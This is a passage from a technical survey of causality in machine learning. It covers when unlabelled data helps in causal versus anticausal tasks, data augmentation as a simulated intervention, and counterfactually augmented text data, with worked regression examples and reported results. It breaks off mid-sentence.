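Simulations avoid the sorting problem. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) generated 100 datasets for each of seven causal graphs and gave the learner 40 labelled and up to 10,000 unlabelled examples. When X caused Y and the learner had 10,000 unlabelled examples, the average change in accuracy from seven standard methods ranged from −0.8 to +0.2 percentage points. There was room for improvement, since supplying the missing labels raised accuracy by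 4.8 points.

When Y caused X, supplying the labels raised accuracy by 9.0 points, but most standard methods helped little. Five changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and one reduced it by 19.6. Only virtual adversarial training, which penalises predictions that change when the input changes slightly, did better, with a gain of 3.3 points. Because the simulation chose the causes and mechanisms separately, the causal result confirms the logic of the argument but does not show that real mechanisms are independent. The anticausal result shows that the benefit of unlabelled data also depends heavily on whether the method suits the data.

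### Causes and effects together

Many real tasks are neither purely causal nor purely anticausal. A doctor diagnosing a disease looks at risk factors such as age and smoking, which may be causes, and at symptoms and test results, which are effects. Write C for the cause features and E for the effect features. C may influence both Y and E, and Y influences E. von Kügelgen and colleagues compare two ways to factorise what remains once C is known:

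P(Y, E | C) = P(Y | C) × P(E | C, Y) = P(E | C) × P(Y | C, E)

The first product consists of separate mechanisms. The second contains P(Y | C, E), which the learner wants, and P(E | C), which it can estimate from unlabelled data. These two may share information, but P(C) alone doesn't help estimate P(Y | C, E). In the extreme case where a test result almost always matches the diagnosis, unlabelled patients with known risk factors and test results are almost as informative as labelled patients.

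This leads to the conditional cluster assumption, that examples in the same cluster of E given C have the same label. In one illustration, E is a straight-line function of C, with a different line for each class. The points (−4, −2) and (4, 2) are far apart, but both lie on the line E = 0.5 × C, so they have the same label. Methods that group nearby points would separate them, and von Kügelgen and colleagues calculate that these methods would mislabel almost half the data.

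Their method, conditional self-learning, fits one regression of E on C for each class. It then finds the unlabelled example closest to either curve, gives it that curve's label, refits and repeats. They tested it on three synthetic datasets with 10 labelled examples each and two medical datasets with 20 each. They added 200 unlabelled examples to each dataset and averaged the results over 100 runs. It was the only method to beat ordinary logistic regression on all five datasets. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.9% for diabetes and from 52.6% to 71.9% for heart disease.

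Not all of this improvement comes from unlabelled data. A causal model trained only on the labelled examples reached 66.9% for diabetes, higher than conditional self-learning. For heart disease, a standard semi-supervised method that ignores causal structure reached 74.6%. The results got worse when von Kügelgen and colleagues swapped the cause and effect features, so the split between causes and effects also has to be right.

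Moore and colleagues found larger gains in simulations where some features were causes of Y and others were effects. Their method learns a model of each mechanism, uses these models to generate artificial labelled examples, and trains a classifier on them. When the effects depended only on Y, the method gained 16.2 of a possible 22.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the best standard method. On two real datasets, about breast cancer and cell signalling, the better of its two versions gained only about 2 points.

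### Language tasks

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) repeats this sorting for language tasks on a larger scale, classifying each task by how people collected the data. Summarisation and grammatical parsing are causal, because someone reads a text and then writes the summary or parse. Recognising the sentiment of a review is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion caused the text.

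In a collection of published results covering 55 causal and 50 anticausal cases, semi-supervised learning improved the causal tasks by an average of 0.04 points (standard deviation 4.23) and the anticausal tasks by 1.70 points (standard deviation 2.05). The difference between the means is statistically significant (p = 0.011). However, some causal tasks gained or lost several points, so a task's causal direction is a poor predictor of any single result.

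Jin and colleagues also looked at supervised domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of text learns from a small labelled sample of another. Here the principle of independent mechanisms favours causal tasks, because P(Y | X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. The gains were 5.18 points for 22 causal cases and 1.26 for 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023), the opposite order to that found for semi-supervised learning. This is evidence against the explanation that additional data is simply of little use in the causal tasks.

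However, the groups also differ in their outputs, since many of the causal tasks require a whole text or parse, while the tasks listed as typically anticausal require only a category. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias and uneven research effort may have exaggerated the differences.

They also ran an experiment that controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which is its own inverse, and then added noise to one side to make it the effect. Semi-supervised learning raised the score, which measures overlap with the correct text, by 1.8 and 4.1 points for predicting the effect and by 38.0 points in both cases for predicting the cause. The method may have contributed to the size of this difference, because its additional training task was to restore corrupted text, which resembles recovering a clean cause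 from a noisy effect.

A third test checked the premise that cause and mechanism share no information. If this is true, compressing the original sentences first, and then the translations given the originals, should take less space than the reverse order. This held for five of six translation datasets. For English originals and Spanish translations, the total was 2,080 kilobits in the causal order and 2,427 in the reverse. The exception was French originals with English translations, which took 759 kilobits in the causal order and 703 in the reverse. A fair coin would land heads at least five times in six flips about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the principle applies to language.

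### Labels that people add afterwards

The causal direction of a task often depends on who supplied the labels. Jin and colleagues give the example of classifying the intent behind a message, which is anticausal if the writers state their own intent and causal if other people infer it. Question answering can also be causal or anticausal. In one well-known dataset, annotators wrote questions to fit existing answers, while in another, annotators answered existing search queries.

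In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues described three ways to collect handwritten digits. The image causes the label only when someone labels a finished image, so the argument implies that unlabelled images should be useless only in that case. But all three procedures could produce the same images with the same labels, and any learning method would then perform the same on all three, which is a serious difficulty for the argument.

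The best reply is that the third premise fails when someone labels finished digits, because the annotator learned to read from digits that people write. The mechanism that produces the label is therefore not independent of the distribution of images. The writer's intention causes the image, the image causes the label, and the label nearly always matches the intention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that some mechanisms may have evolved together in this way. In the earlier example, an annotator who had learned to recognise the two species by size would place the boundary near 0, where the valley is, while the crate manufacturer could have placed it anywhere.

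The same reply applies to photographs. People label them after seeing them, but the label usually records something that was true before the camera took the picture, such as an animal's species. But the argument gives no reason to expect unlabelled pictures to help predict a label such as whether a picture's average brightness exceeds an arbitrary limit.

If this reply treats every causal task that benefits from unlabelled data as having a dependent mechanism, no result can contradict the argument. The argument is testable only if researchers can classify tasks before seeing the results, for example by whether the label recovers a fact that existed before the input. Jin and colleagues classified tasks by the order of data collection, so their causal group may include tasks that would not count as causal under this criterion.

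### Knowing where accuracy matters

Unlabelled inputs can also be useful without carrying any information about P(Y | X). Suppose Y := X², and the learner can fit only straight lines. The line with the lowest squared error has a slope of 1 if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 2 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Suppose also that most of the labelled examples lie below 1, but a large unlabelled sample shows that half of all inputs lie above 1. The learner can then give more weight to its few labelled examples above 1 and fit a better line, even though X causes Y.

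von Kügelgen and colleagues reply that the argument concerns the estimate of P(Y | X), while the risk is an average over P(X) as well. Knowing P(X) does not improve the prediction for any particular input, but it shows which inputs a limited model should get right. They cite proofs that semi-supervised versions of some classifiers improve a measure of loss on the unlabelled examples whatever the causal direction. The claim that unlabelled data is useless for causal tasks therefore holds only in a narrower sense than the slogan suggests.

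### From semi-supervised to self-supervised learning

A self-supervised model usually learns its representation before anyone has chosen a target, so there is no single direction of prediction. The same measurements of animals could later be used to predict species or crates. A representation that kept only each animal's cluster would be ideal for predicting species, but a classifier that used it to predict crates would be wrong about 25% of the time, however many labels it had. The core of the argument therefore still applies to self-supervised learning. Nothing learned from P(X) alone can be expected to suit a target whose mechanism is independent of P(X).

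For images, the argument is more useful when the causes are latent factors rather than the target. Factors such as shape and lighting cause the pixels, so the distribution of images may contain information about how to recover them. A representation that separates these factors can help predict any label that depends on a few of them, including labels that annotators add later. Theorems about contrastive learning address whether a method recovers the factors, under their own assumptions.

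Self-supervised methods also use information that the 2012 argument does not cover. One source is the designer's choice of alterations in a contrastive method, as in the recolouring example. Another is a language model's training text, which contains many outputs as well as inputs, such as summaries next to the articles they summarise. Schölkopf and colleagues noted that additional outputs can help even in the causal direction if the noise is additive, and the study by Jin and colleagues excluded methods that use them. A language model that learns to summarise from such text is therefore not a counterexample to the 2012 argument.

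There is little direct evidence on self-supervised learning. Some semi-supervised methods in Jin and colleagues' study train on language modelling at the same time, but the reported averages combine them with self-training, co-training and other methods.

The argument also does not imply robustness, because it concerns only accuracy on the distribution that supplied the unlabelled data. Clusters in that distribution need not correspond to the intended classes. For example, if the photographs show cows in pasture and camels in desert, a learner that finds two clusters may have grouped the photographs by landscape rather than by animal.

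## Data augmentation as a simulated intervention

A learner that groups photographs by landscape would do better if somebody had photographed every animal in every landscape. Data augmentation is an easier substitute, in which a program edits existing photographs. To work out when such an edit has the same effect on the data as a real intervention, Ilse and colleagues model what causes the image. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at what determines the label.

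### Editing the image instead of the world

The earlier equations for cows and camels simplify the graph that Ilse and colleagues use. The country is the hidden confounder c, the landscape is the environment d and the animal is the label y. In the full version, the environment causes one group of latent factors, h_d, such as the colour and texture of the ground, and the label causes another, h_y, such as the animal's shape. Leaving out the noise terms, the graph is:

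d ← c → y,  d → h_d,  y → h_y,  x := f(h_d, h_y)

Setting h_d at random would remove its correlation with y, just as laying turf under every animal would in the earlier example.

An augmentation cannot reach h_d, because it starts from the finished image. It can still imitate the intervention if it satisfies a condition called intervention-augmentation equivariance:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

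On the left, a program edits the image, while on the right, someone changes the latent factor and the world then produces a new image. If every edit matches some intervention on h_d in this way, the edited photographs are samples from the intervened model, and no one has to change the physical scene to get them.

Symmetry groups provide exact examples. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a plane. Let h_d be the angle a at which a handwritten digit lies on the page. Rotating the picture by an angle b gives a picture of the same digit at angle a + b:

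rotate_b(f(a, h_y)) = f(a + b, h_y)

The range of b determines how thorough the intervention is. If b is uniform over the full circle, so is a + b, and the angle no longer carries any information about the environment. But if the digits lie at 0° in one environment and at 60° in another, and the program rotates them by at most 15° either way, the two ranges of angles do not overlap, so a classifier can still tell the environments apart.

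Many ordinary edits satisfy the condition only approximately. Shifting a photograph leaves an empty strip to fill in, and brightening it can turn pale areas a uniform white. Some interventions have no matching edit. If a photograph shows only the left side of a cow, no operation on its pixels can recover the markings on the right side.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes two augmentations for models that outline organs in scans. One passes the scan through small networks with random weights, which change its intensities but keep the anatomy in place, as a different scanner might. The other changes the appearance of the organ and the background independently, to break any correlation between them. Both rely on the assumption that appearance does not determine where an organ's boundary lies.

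### Choosing the edit that hides the environment

The equation does not identify which edits to use. Ilse and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses from a list of candidates, all of which should leave h_y intact:

1. Set aside validation images from the training environments.
2. For each candidate, train a classifier to predict the environment from augmented images, and record its accuracy on the validation images.
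3. Select the candidate with the lowest accuracy and use it to train the model for the real task.

The reasoning is that if a classifier cannot recognise the environment, little of h_d is left for the final model to use. The restriction on the candidates is essential because painting every image black would hide the environment perfectly but would also hide the label.

Ilse and colleagues report that their algorithm selects augmentations that improve accuracy in unseen environments. However, the selection depended on very small differences. On Colored MNIST, the red and green digits described earlier, the environment classifier was about 50% accurate with every candidate because the two training environments barely differ. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of the images in one environment and 65% in the other, and each feature is evenly split on its own. The best possible classifier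 using only shape and colour would therefore identify the environment 52.5% of the time. Randomising either feature would reduce this to 50%, so the algorithm could not determine which one to randomise without the restriction on candidates.

The opposite happened on PACS, a benchmark whose four environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The classifier was 96–97% accurate with every candidate augmentation, so none came close to hiding the picture's style. Any benefit from the selected augmentation must therefore have come from a much smaller change than the full intervention.

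### Features of the environment worth keeping

Hiding the environment can also remove useful information. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studies camera-trap pictures, where the background shows the habitat. Wild African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, so the habitat helps identify an animal that is blurred or partly hidden. Other background details, such as whether two or three trees are in view, correlate with the species only by coincidence.

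Gao and colleagues therefore randomise only the coincidental details, a method they call targeted augmentation. For the camera traps, their program cuts out the animal and pastes it onto a different background from a camera that has also recorded that species. This raised the best previous score on unseen cameras from 33.3% to 36.5%. For tumour detection in tissue slides from different hospitals, varying the stain colour raised the score from 75.3% to 90.5%. For bird calls, pasting calls into other recordings from the same region and varying the recording level raised the score from 31.8% to 37.8%.

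Their analysis of a linear model shows why more pictures from the same cameras would not be enough. If the training data come from only a few cameras, and those in savanna all happen to have two trees in view, a model can use the trees to predict the habitat. More pictures from these cameras only repeat the coincidence. The problem arises when there are fewer training environments than features that depend on the environment. Randomising the spurious features reduces the number of such features, so fewer environments are needed.

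Whether to keep the habitat depends on where the model will be used. Gao and colleagues assume that new cameras come from the same population as the training cameras. If the model also had to classify zoo photographs, relying on the habitat could cause errors, and randomising the whole background might be safer.

### A regression with one spurious feature

A small regression shows how an edit can reduce the influence of a confounder that nobody has measured. Let

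Y := X₁ + C,  X₂ := C + N

where X₁, C and N are independent with variance 1, and the learner sees only X₁, X₂ and Y. X₂ has no effect on Y, so its true causal weight is 0, while that of X₁ is 1. Ordinary regression gets X₁ right but gives X₂ a weight of

Cov(X₂, Y) / Var(X₂) = 1/2

because X₂ carries information about C. Now add independent noise with standard deviation g to X₂ in each training example, and leave Y as it was. The covariance is still 1, but the variance rises to 2 + g², so the weight becomes 1/(2 + g²).

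The table compares the resulting models on unaltered inputs. The last column gives the error after an intervention that sets X₂ independently of C while keeping its variance at 2.

| Noise added to X₂ in training | Weight on X₂ | Mean squared error without the intervention | Mean squared error with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| g = 1 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| g = 2 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
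| X₂ left out entirely | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Stronger noise makes the model more robust, but less accurate as long as nothing changes.

The effect also depends on which feature is perturbed. An additional input unrelated to all the other variables would have a weight of 0 with or without added noise, so perturbing it would change nothing. Perturbing X₁ does harm because Y depends on X₁, so the old value of Y no longer fits the altered input. With g = 1, the weight on X₁ falls from 1 to 1/2, and both errors rise by 0.25.

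### When the outcome ignores the edit

Akbar and colleagues generalise this example. In their model, Y is the sum of f(X), noise and the effect of a hidden confounder that may also influence X. They call an augmentation outcome-invariant if the edit leaves f(X) unchanged for every input. The augmented data then have the same distribution as if the edit were part of the mechanism that produces X. Changing the mechanism in this way is a soft intervention, whereas a hard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value. The distributions match because X affects Y only through f(X), so Y would have been the same with the edited X.

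Their theorem covers linear models with Gaussian variables, in which the augmentation adds Gaussian noise along directions that f ignores. They measure bias as the extra squared error, compared with f, when someone sets X independently of the confounder. For the regression above, this is the last column of the table minus 1. They prove that augmentation never increases this bias, and reduces it only if the noise perturbs spurious features. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so the improvement does not come from reducing overfitting.

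What counts as a spurious feature here needs some care. Let b be the vector of errors in the ordinary regression weights, Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs and S that of the added noise. After augmentation, the errors become

(Σ + S)⁻¹ Σ b

which equals b exactly when Sb = 0. Noise therefore helps if it affects a direction in which the ordinary weights are wrong. Akbar and colleagues state the condition in terms of the correlation between the perturbed features and the part of Y that f does not explain. The two versions agree if the perturbed features are uncorrelated with the other inputs, but not in general.

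For example, suppose the learner can also observe X₃ := N. Ordinary regression can then recover C exactly by giving X₂ and X₃ weights of 1 and −1. Adding noise with g = 1 to X₃ alone changes these weights to 2/3 and −1/3 and reduces the bias from 1 to 5/9, even though X₃ is uncorrelated with C and so, by the published condition, perturbing it should make no difference.

The guarantee also applies only to the total error. When one feature becomes noisy, regression may shift weight to a correlated feature, which can move that feature's weight further from its true value.

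Akbar and colleagues also propose a stronger method based on instrumental variables. In econometrics, an instrumental variable is a source of variation that is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The random settings of an augmentation resemble one, but they carry no information about Y because f ignores them, so they cannot identify f. The method therefore adds the ordinary loss, multiplied by a constant α, to an instrumental-variable loss. In the regression example, it gives X₂ a weight of

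1 / (2 + g² × (1 + 1/α))

With g = 1 and α = 1/3, the weight is 1/6, the same as for ordinary augmentation with g = 2. In the linear model, the method minimises the worst-case loss over a set of edits that grows as α gets smaller.

### Experiments with a fixed number of examples

Akbar and colleagues kept the augmented datasets the same size as the originals to separate the reduction in confounding from the usual benefits of extra data. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 0 means it has recovered f and 0.5 means its error is the same as that of a model that assumes X has no effect.

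In a linear simulation with 32 inputs and 2,048 examples, ordinary regression got worse as the confounding increased. Augmentation brought the estimates closer to f, and the instrument-like method brought them closer still. The test was favourable because the program added noise along all 31 directions that f ignores, and knowing those directions reveals f except for its sign and size. The results were similar when the program used each direction with probability two-thirds.

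The second experiment used a physical device in which a laptop screen displayed images of 3 × 3 pixels, which affected the voltage in a light sensor. A hidden variable controlled two LEDs, one affecting the webcam that recorded the images and the other affecting the sensor. The scores are averages over 12 datasets, and the last column gives the range for three ways of choosing α.

| Augmentation | Ordinary regression | With augmentation | With the instrument-like method |
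|---|---|---|---|
| rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.619–0.623 |
| random rearrangement of pixels | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527–0.540 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639–0.662 |
| all of these | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509–0.574 |

Every augmentation improved on ordinary regression. The instrument-like method did visibly better than plain augmentation only with Gaussian noise, and that difference was smaller than the standard errors, which were mostly between 0.08 and 0.09. The best scores were still slightly above 0.5, so on average the estimates were about as far from f as an estimate that the image has no effect. Gaussian noise also does not clearly meet the theorem's condition, because changing a pixel's brightness should change the light that reaches the sensor.

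On Colored MNIST, Akbar and colleagues made small random changes to the images' hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Augmentation did substantially better than ordinary training, and a version of the instrument-like method did best. They point out that these edits do not directly manipulate the spurious colour. However, changing the hue alters it slightly, so the improvement does not contradict the theorem.

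### More data or different data

In the regression example, adding noise to the existing examples changes the weight on X₂ without increasing the number of examples. A million more examples from the same distribution, or a million exact copies, would leave the weight at 1/2. Most people use augmentation to enlarge a dataset and reduce overfitting, but enlarging the dataset cannot remove the bias in this example.

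Augmentation often does both at once, which makes its benefits hard to attribute. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (2026) separates them by comparing a method that uses a known causal graph with several generative models that produce additional examples without one. The data come from the Causal Chamber, an apparatus whose physical construction determines the graph. The causal method had the lowest error on held-out data, while several generative models did worse than no augmentation. Extra examples alone therefore do not explain the improvement, though lower error on held-out data is not direct evidence of robustness to new environments.

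### Is an edited photograph a counterfactual?

*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) places counterfactuals one level above interventions on a "ladder of causation". An edited photograph of a cow seems to belong on the counterfactual level, because it appears to show what the camera would have recorded if that same cow had been standing on sand. The edit does provide this counterfactual if the equivariance equation holds for each image with its noise unchanged.

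The average training loss depends only on the distribution of edited images and labels, so individual images can be wrong as long as the distribution is correct. Suppose a program changes the landscape perfectly but also replaces the camera's random noise with fresh noise of the same kind. None of its pictures is exactly the one the camera would have taken, but they have the same distribution as pictures from a real intervention.

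Akbar and colleagues make use of this difference. They note that methods based on counterfactuals require strong assumptions, such as access to the full causal model, its graph or additional variables, whereas their own result needs only outcome invariance. With only this assumption, the edited data can't be used to answer questions about individuals. For example, a scan with altered intensities may help train a robust classifier even if it doesn't show what that patient's scan would have looked like on another machine.

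### How much one has to know

Adding noise to X₂ reduces its weight but never quite removes it. Requiring the model's output to stay the same whenever X₂ changes would set the weight to 0 immediately. Wang and colleagues base their method on requirements of this kind. They assume that the label depends on the input only through a causal feature g(X) and independent noise η:

Y = m(g(X), η)

A causal invariant transformation is any edit T that leaves the causal feature g(x) unchanged, so that g(T(x)) = g(x). Minimising the maximum loss over all such edits can yield a worst-case optimal model from a single training environment. There may be infinitely many of these edits, but Wang and colleagues prove that a smaller collection is enough if it can turn any input into any other input with the same causal feature in a finite number of steps. For instance, repeated rotation by one degree produces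 every rotation by a whole number of degrees. One then minimises the average loss, but only over models whose output does not change under any edit in the collection.

This approach doesn't require anyone to write down g, which is an advantage because it is much easier to know that a cow on a new background is still a cow than to specify which pixels make up its outline. But the collection of augmentations has to connect every pair of images with the same causal feature, however different their backgrounds, lighting and styles. Rotations and colour changes don't meet this requirement, because they cannot turn a pasture into a beach. The assumption that η is independent of g(X) is also restrictive, because it rules out a hidden confounder that affects both the causal feature and the label.

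In practice, Wang and colleagues use a few edits and penalise the model for the largest difference between its output for an image and its outputs for the edited copies. They tested this on another coloured version of MNIST, in which each of the ten digits has its own set of colours in training but random colours at test. The edited copies were the original greyscale images. Their method reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for ordinary training on the same coloured and greyscale images. Ordinary training probably fails because the network can still rely on colour in the coloured images and use shape only in the greyscale ones. The greyscale copies never show a digit in misleading colours, so training on them does not discourage this.

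For PACS, Wang and colleagues trained networks to translate pictures from one style to another. Their method averaged 88.4% accuracy over the four styles, with each style left out of training when it was tested. Ordinary training averaged 85.5% without the translated pictures and 85.7% with them. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from making the model treat each picture and its translated copies alike, rather than from adding the copies to the training data.

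## Counterfactual text examples and the invariance each causal direction requires

The result from Akbar and colleagues covers edits that leave the outcome unchanged. Researchers have also tried the opposite with text, changing the label and as little else as possible. This produces counterfactually augmented data, which pairs each original text with an edited version that has a different label.

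### Flipping the label with a small edit

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One revision changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it. The final dataset has 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

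The pairs work by breaking correlations, which nobody has to identify in advance. Suppose 80% of the original horror reviews are negative. Workers have no reason to delete "horror", so each horror review gains a twin that contains the word but has the opposite label. In the combined data, exactly half of the reviews containing "horror" are negative, and the word alone no longer predicts the label.

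A linear classifier trained on the original reviews was 80.0% accurate on other originals but only 51.0% accurate on edited ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 83.7% and 87.3%. The tests on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets are better evidence of robustness, because nobody had edited those texts. Across five types of classifier and these three test sets, training on the paired data gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. For BERT, a pre-trained language model, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

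Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit examples for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis, one at a time, to produce each of the other two labels. BERT trained on the resulting 8,300 examples was 67.1% accurate on edited pairs, against 55.4% after training on 8,300 originals. The edited test pairs came from the same procedure as the edited training pairs, so this gain may not carry over to other text.

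### Noise on the words that matter

Why would a model use the word "horror" at all if it can see the words that express the opinion? Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, answer with a linear model. With all coefficients set to 1, it is

X₁ := Z + U₁,  X₂ := Z + U₂,  Y := X₁ + U₃

X₁ stands for the wording that determines the label, X₂ for an irrelevant feature such as genre, and Z for a hidden common cause. If Z and the noise terms each have variance 1, ordinary regression gives X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of 0. Adding measurement noise of variance 1 to X₁ changes the weights to 3/5 and 1/5, because X₂ then helps predict the true X₁. Text has no measurement noise, but the 2020 paper argues that a network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect.

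An editor who rewrites the opinion sets X₁ independently of Z. The weight on X₂ is then 0, however noisy X₁ is. The paper also gives an anticausal version, in which the reviewer's opinion causes the wording. In that version, the editor simulates an intervention on the label by writing the review as it would have read if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion.

The model also predicts that extra noise on X₁ pushes a learner towards spurious features and hurts its accuracy most in new domains, while noise on X₂ does the reverse, as in the earlier regression with a spurious feature. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. For a linear classifier, replacing the words that editors had changed lowered accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews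 but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell in both cases, by 31.4 points in the first and 13.6 in the second. The pattern did not appear when automatic methods chose the "important" words, which suggests that the editors had identified something these methods missed.

### Edits that cover too few features

The benefits for natural language inference disappeared when the augmented data was compared with an equal amount of unedited data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but pre-trained on more text, on the same 8,300 augmented examples and on random samples of 8,300 unedited ones. On MNLI, a dataset for the same task with more varied sources, the augmented data gave no better results. It did improve on the 1,700 original examples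 it was based on, so the edits were useful as additional data. But new examples were just as useful, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that they take about as long to write. Edited copies also repeat most of their originals' wording, and the augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited data.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the numeral appears equally often with both labels, so a learner can ignore it for the same reason it could ignore "horror".

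A small calculation shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose a text contains three cues: a causal one that editors change, a causal one that they leave alone, and a spurious one. Given the label, the cues are independent normal variables, each with variance 1 and a mean of 1 or −1. A classifier trained on the originals gives all three equal weight, while one trained on the pairs uses only the edited cue. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers when the spurious cue stays as it was in training, becomes random or reverses.

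| Cues used | Spurious cue unchanged | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three equally (originals) | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| edited cue only (pairs) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| edited cue, with half weight on the other two | 94.9% | 89.0% | 79.3% |
| both causal cues (ideal) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Training on the pairs improves worst-case performance but does worse than training on the originals if the spurious cue becomes random. The outcome depends on how much the spurious associations change, so a null result on a dataset such as MNLI is compatible with the theory. Joshi and He prove for a similar linear model that augmenting with incomplete edits can be worse than not augmenting when the edited features carry too little of the signal.

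They sorted edits by type. After training on 1,400 examples in which editors had only inserted words, RoBERTa was 79.3% accurate on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on originals. On edits that changed a negation, it was 55.0% accurate, compared with 69.3% after training on originals. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size led to higher accuracy on MNLI. The advantage of augmented data over originals disappeared above about 2,000 examples, and better pre-training also removed it. BERT scored 60.2% with augmented data and 59.7% with originals, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with originals.

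The edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and hypotheses with negation words were even more likely to be contradictions in the augmented data than in the originals. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that models trained on augmented data were less accurate than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone when tested on an existing dataset that adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis.

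### Recovering what the edits left out

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, accept the diagnosis, which they call myopia, but change the training rather than the data. They suggest that sentiment analysis suffers less than natural language inference because it depends on fewer features, so the edits cover more of them. Their method adds two terms to the loss. The first is the penalty from invariant risk minimisation, with the original and edited texts as two environments. The second makes the representations of each original and its edited version more similar in the parts that do not affect the classifier's output.

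Average accuracy on new domains rose by 1.0 to 5.9 points for sentiment and by 1.2 to 1.7 points for inference. The largest gain was for RoBERTa trained with automatically edited reviews, from 81.6% to 87.5%. But the same model reached 90.3% when trained on the unedited reviews alone, so in that case the method recovered only part of the accuracy lost to poor edits.

Such a penalty also cannot separate every causal cue from a spurious one. In the example with three cues, the unedited causal cue and the spurious cue have the same relation to the label in both the original and the edited texts, so no training method can distinguish them using these data alone. Training can still find a compromise. Fan and colleagues show that a mixture of the two classifiers can be closer to the ideal one than either is, and the table's third row is such a mixture. To separate the cues, a learner needs more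 varied edits or knowledge from another source, such as pre-training.

### Invariance to an attribute

Edits that flip the label teach a model what it should respond to. One can also specify what it should ignore. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write Z for an attribute that should not matter and X(z) for the text as it would have been had Z been z, with everything else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

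f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′

For example, if a review names a comedy actor, swapping in the name of an actor known for romances should not change the predicted star rating.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence that can be tested without counterfactuals. This consequence depends on whether the label came before or after the text, which also affects how useful unlabelled data is.

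Suppose one magazine reviews horror films and another reviews everything else. In the data, 30% of the horror reviews and 70% of the others have a good rating. For simplicity, assume genre affects everything in the text except whether the word "excellent" appears. An invariant predictor can use only the presence or absence of that word, so it predicts a good rating when the word is present.

Suppose a critic chooses a rating and then writes a text to explain it. Horror critics are stricter, so 30% of horror reviews have a good rating, compared with 70% of the others. In every genre, "excellent" appears in 90% of reviews with a good rating and 10% of those with a bad one. If the predictor predicts a good rating whenever "excellent" appears, it does so for 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of horror reviews and 66% of the others. Its predictions should be correlated with genre, because the ratings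 are, but this correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating.

**When the text comes first**, readers rate each review after reading it. "Excellent" appears in half of the reviews in each magazine. The horror magazine's readers give a good rating to 60% of reviews with the word and to none without it. The other magazine's readers give a good rating to all reviews with the word and to 40% of those without it. The overall shares of good ratings are again 30% and 70%, but the predictor now predicts a good rating for half of the reviews in each genre. Comparing only reviews with good ratings creates a correlation between the word and the genre, because a good rating from the horror magazine's stricter readers is stronger evidence that the review contained the word.

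| Order | Predicted good: horror / other | Predicted good among good ratings: horror / other |
|---|---|---|
| rating first | 34% / 66% | 90% / 90% |
| text first | 50% / 50% | 100% / 71% |

In the first case, an invariant prediction is independent of the attribute given the label (f(X) ⊥ Z | Y), and in the second, it is independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label (f(X) ⊥ Z).

The magazine is a confounder in both cases, since it influences both genre and rating. Selection is another way to produce a correlation. Suppose that readers of the two magazines are equally strict, but a website deletes some of the horror reviews that they rated highly. The remaining horror reviews contain "excellent" less often, so outright independence fails. The deletions depended only on genre and rating, however, so independence given the rating can still hold. The theorem distinguishes three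 cases:

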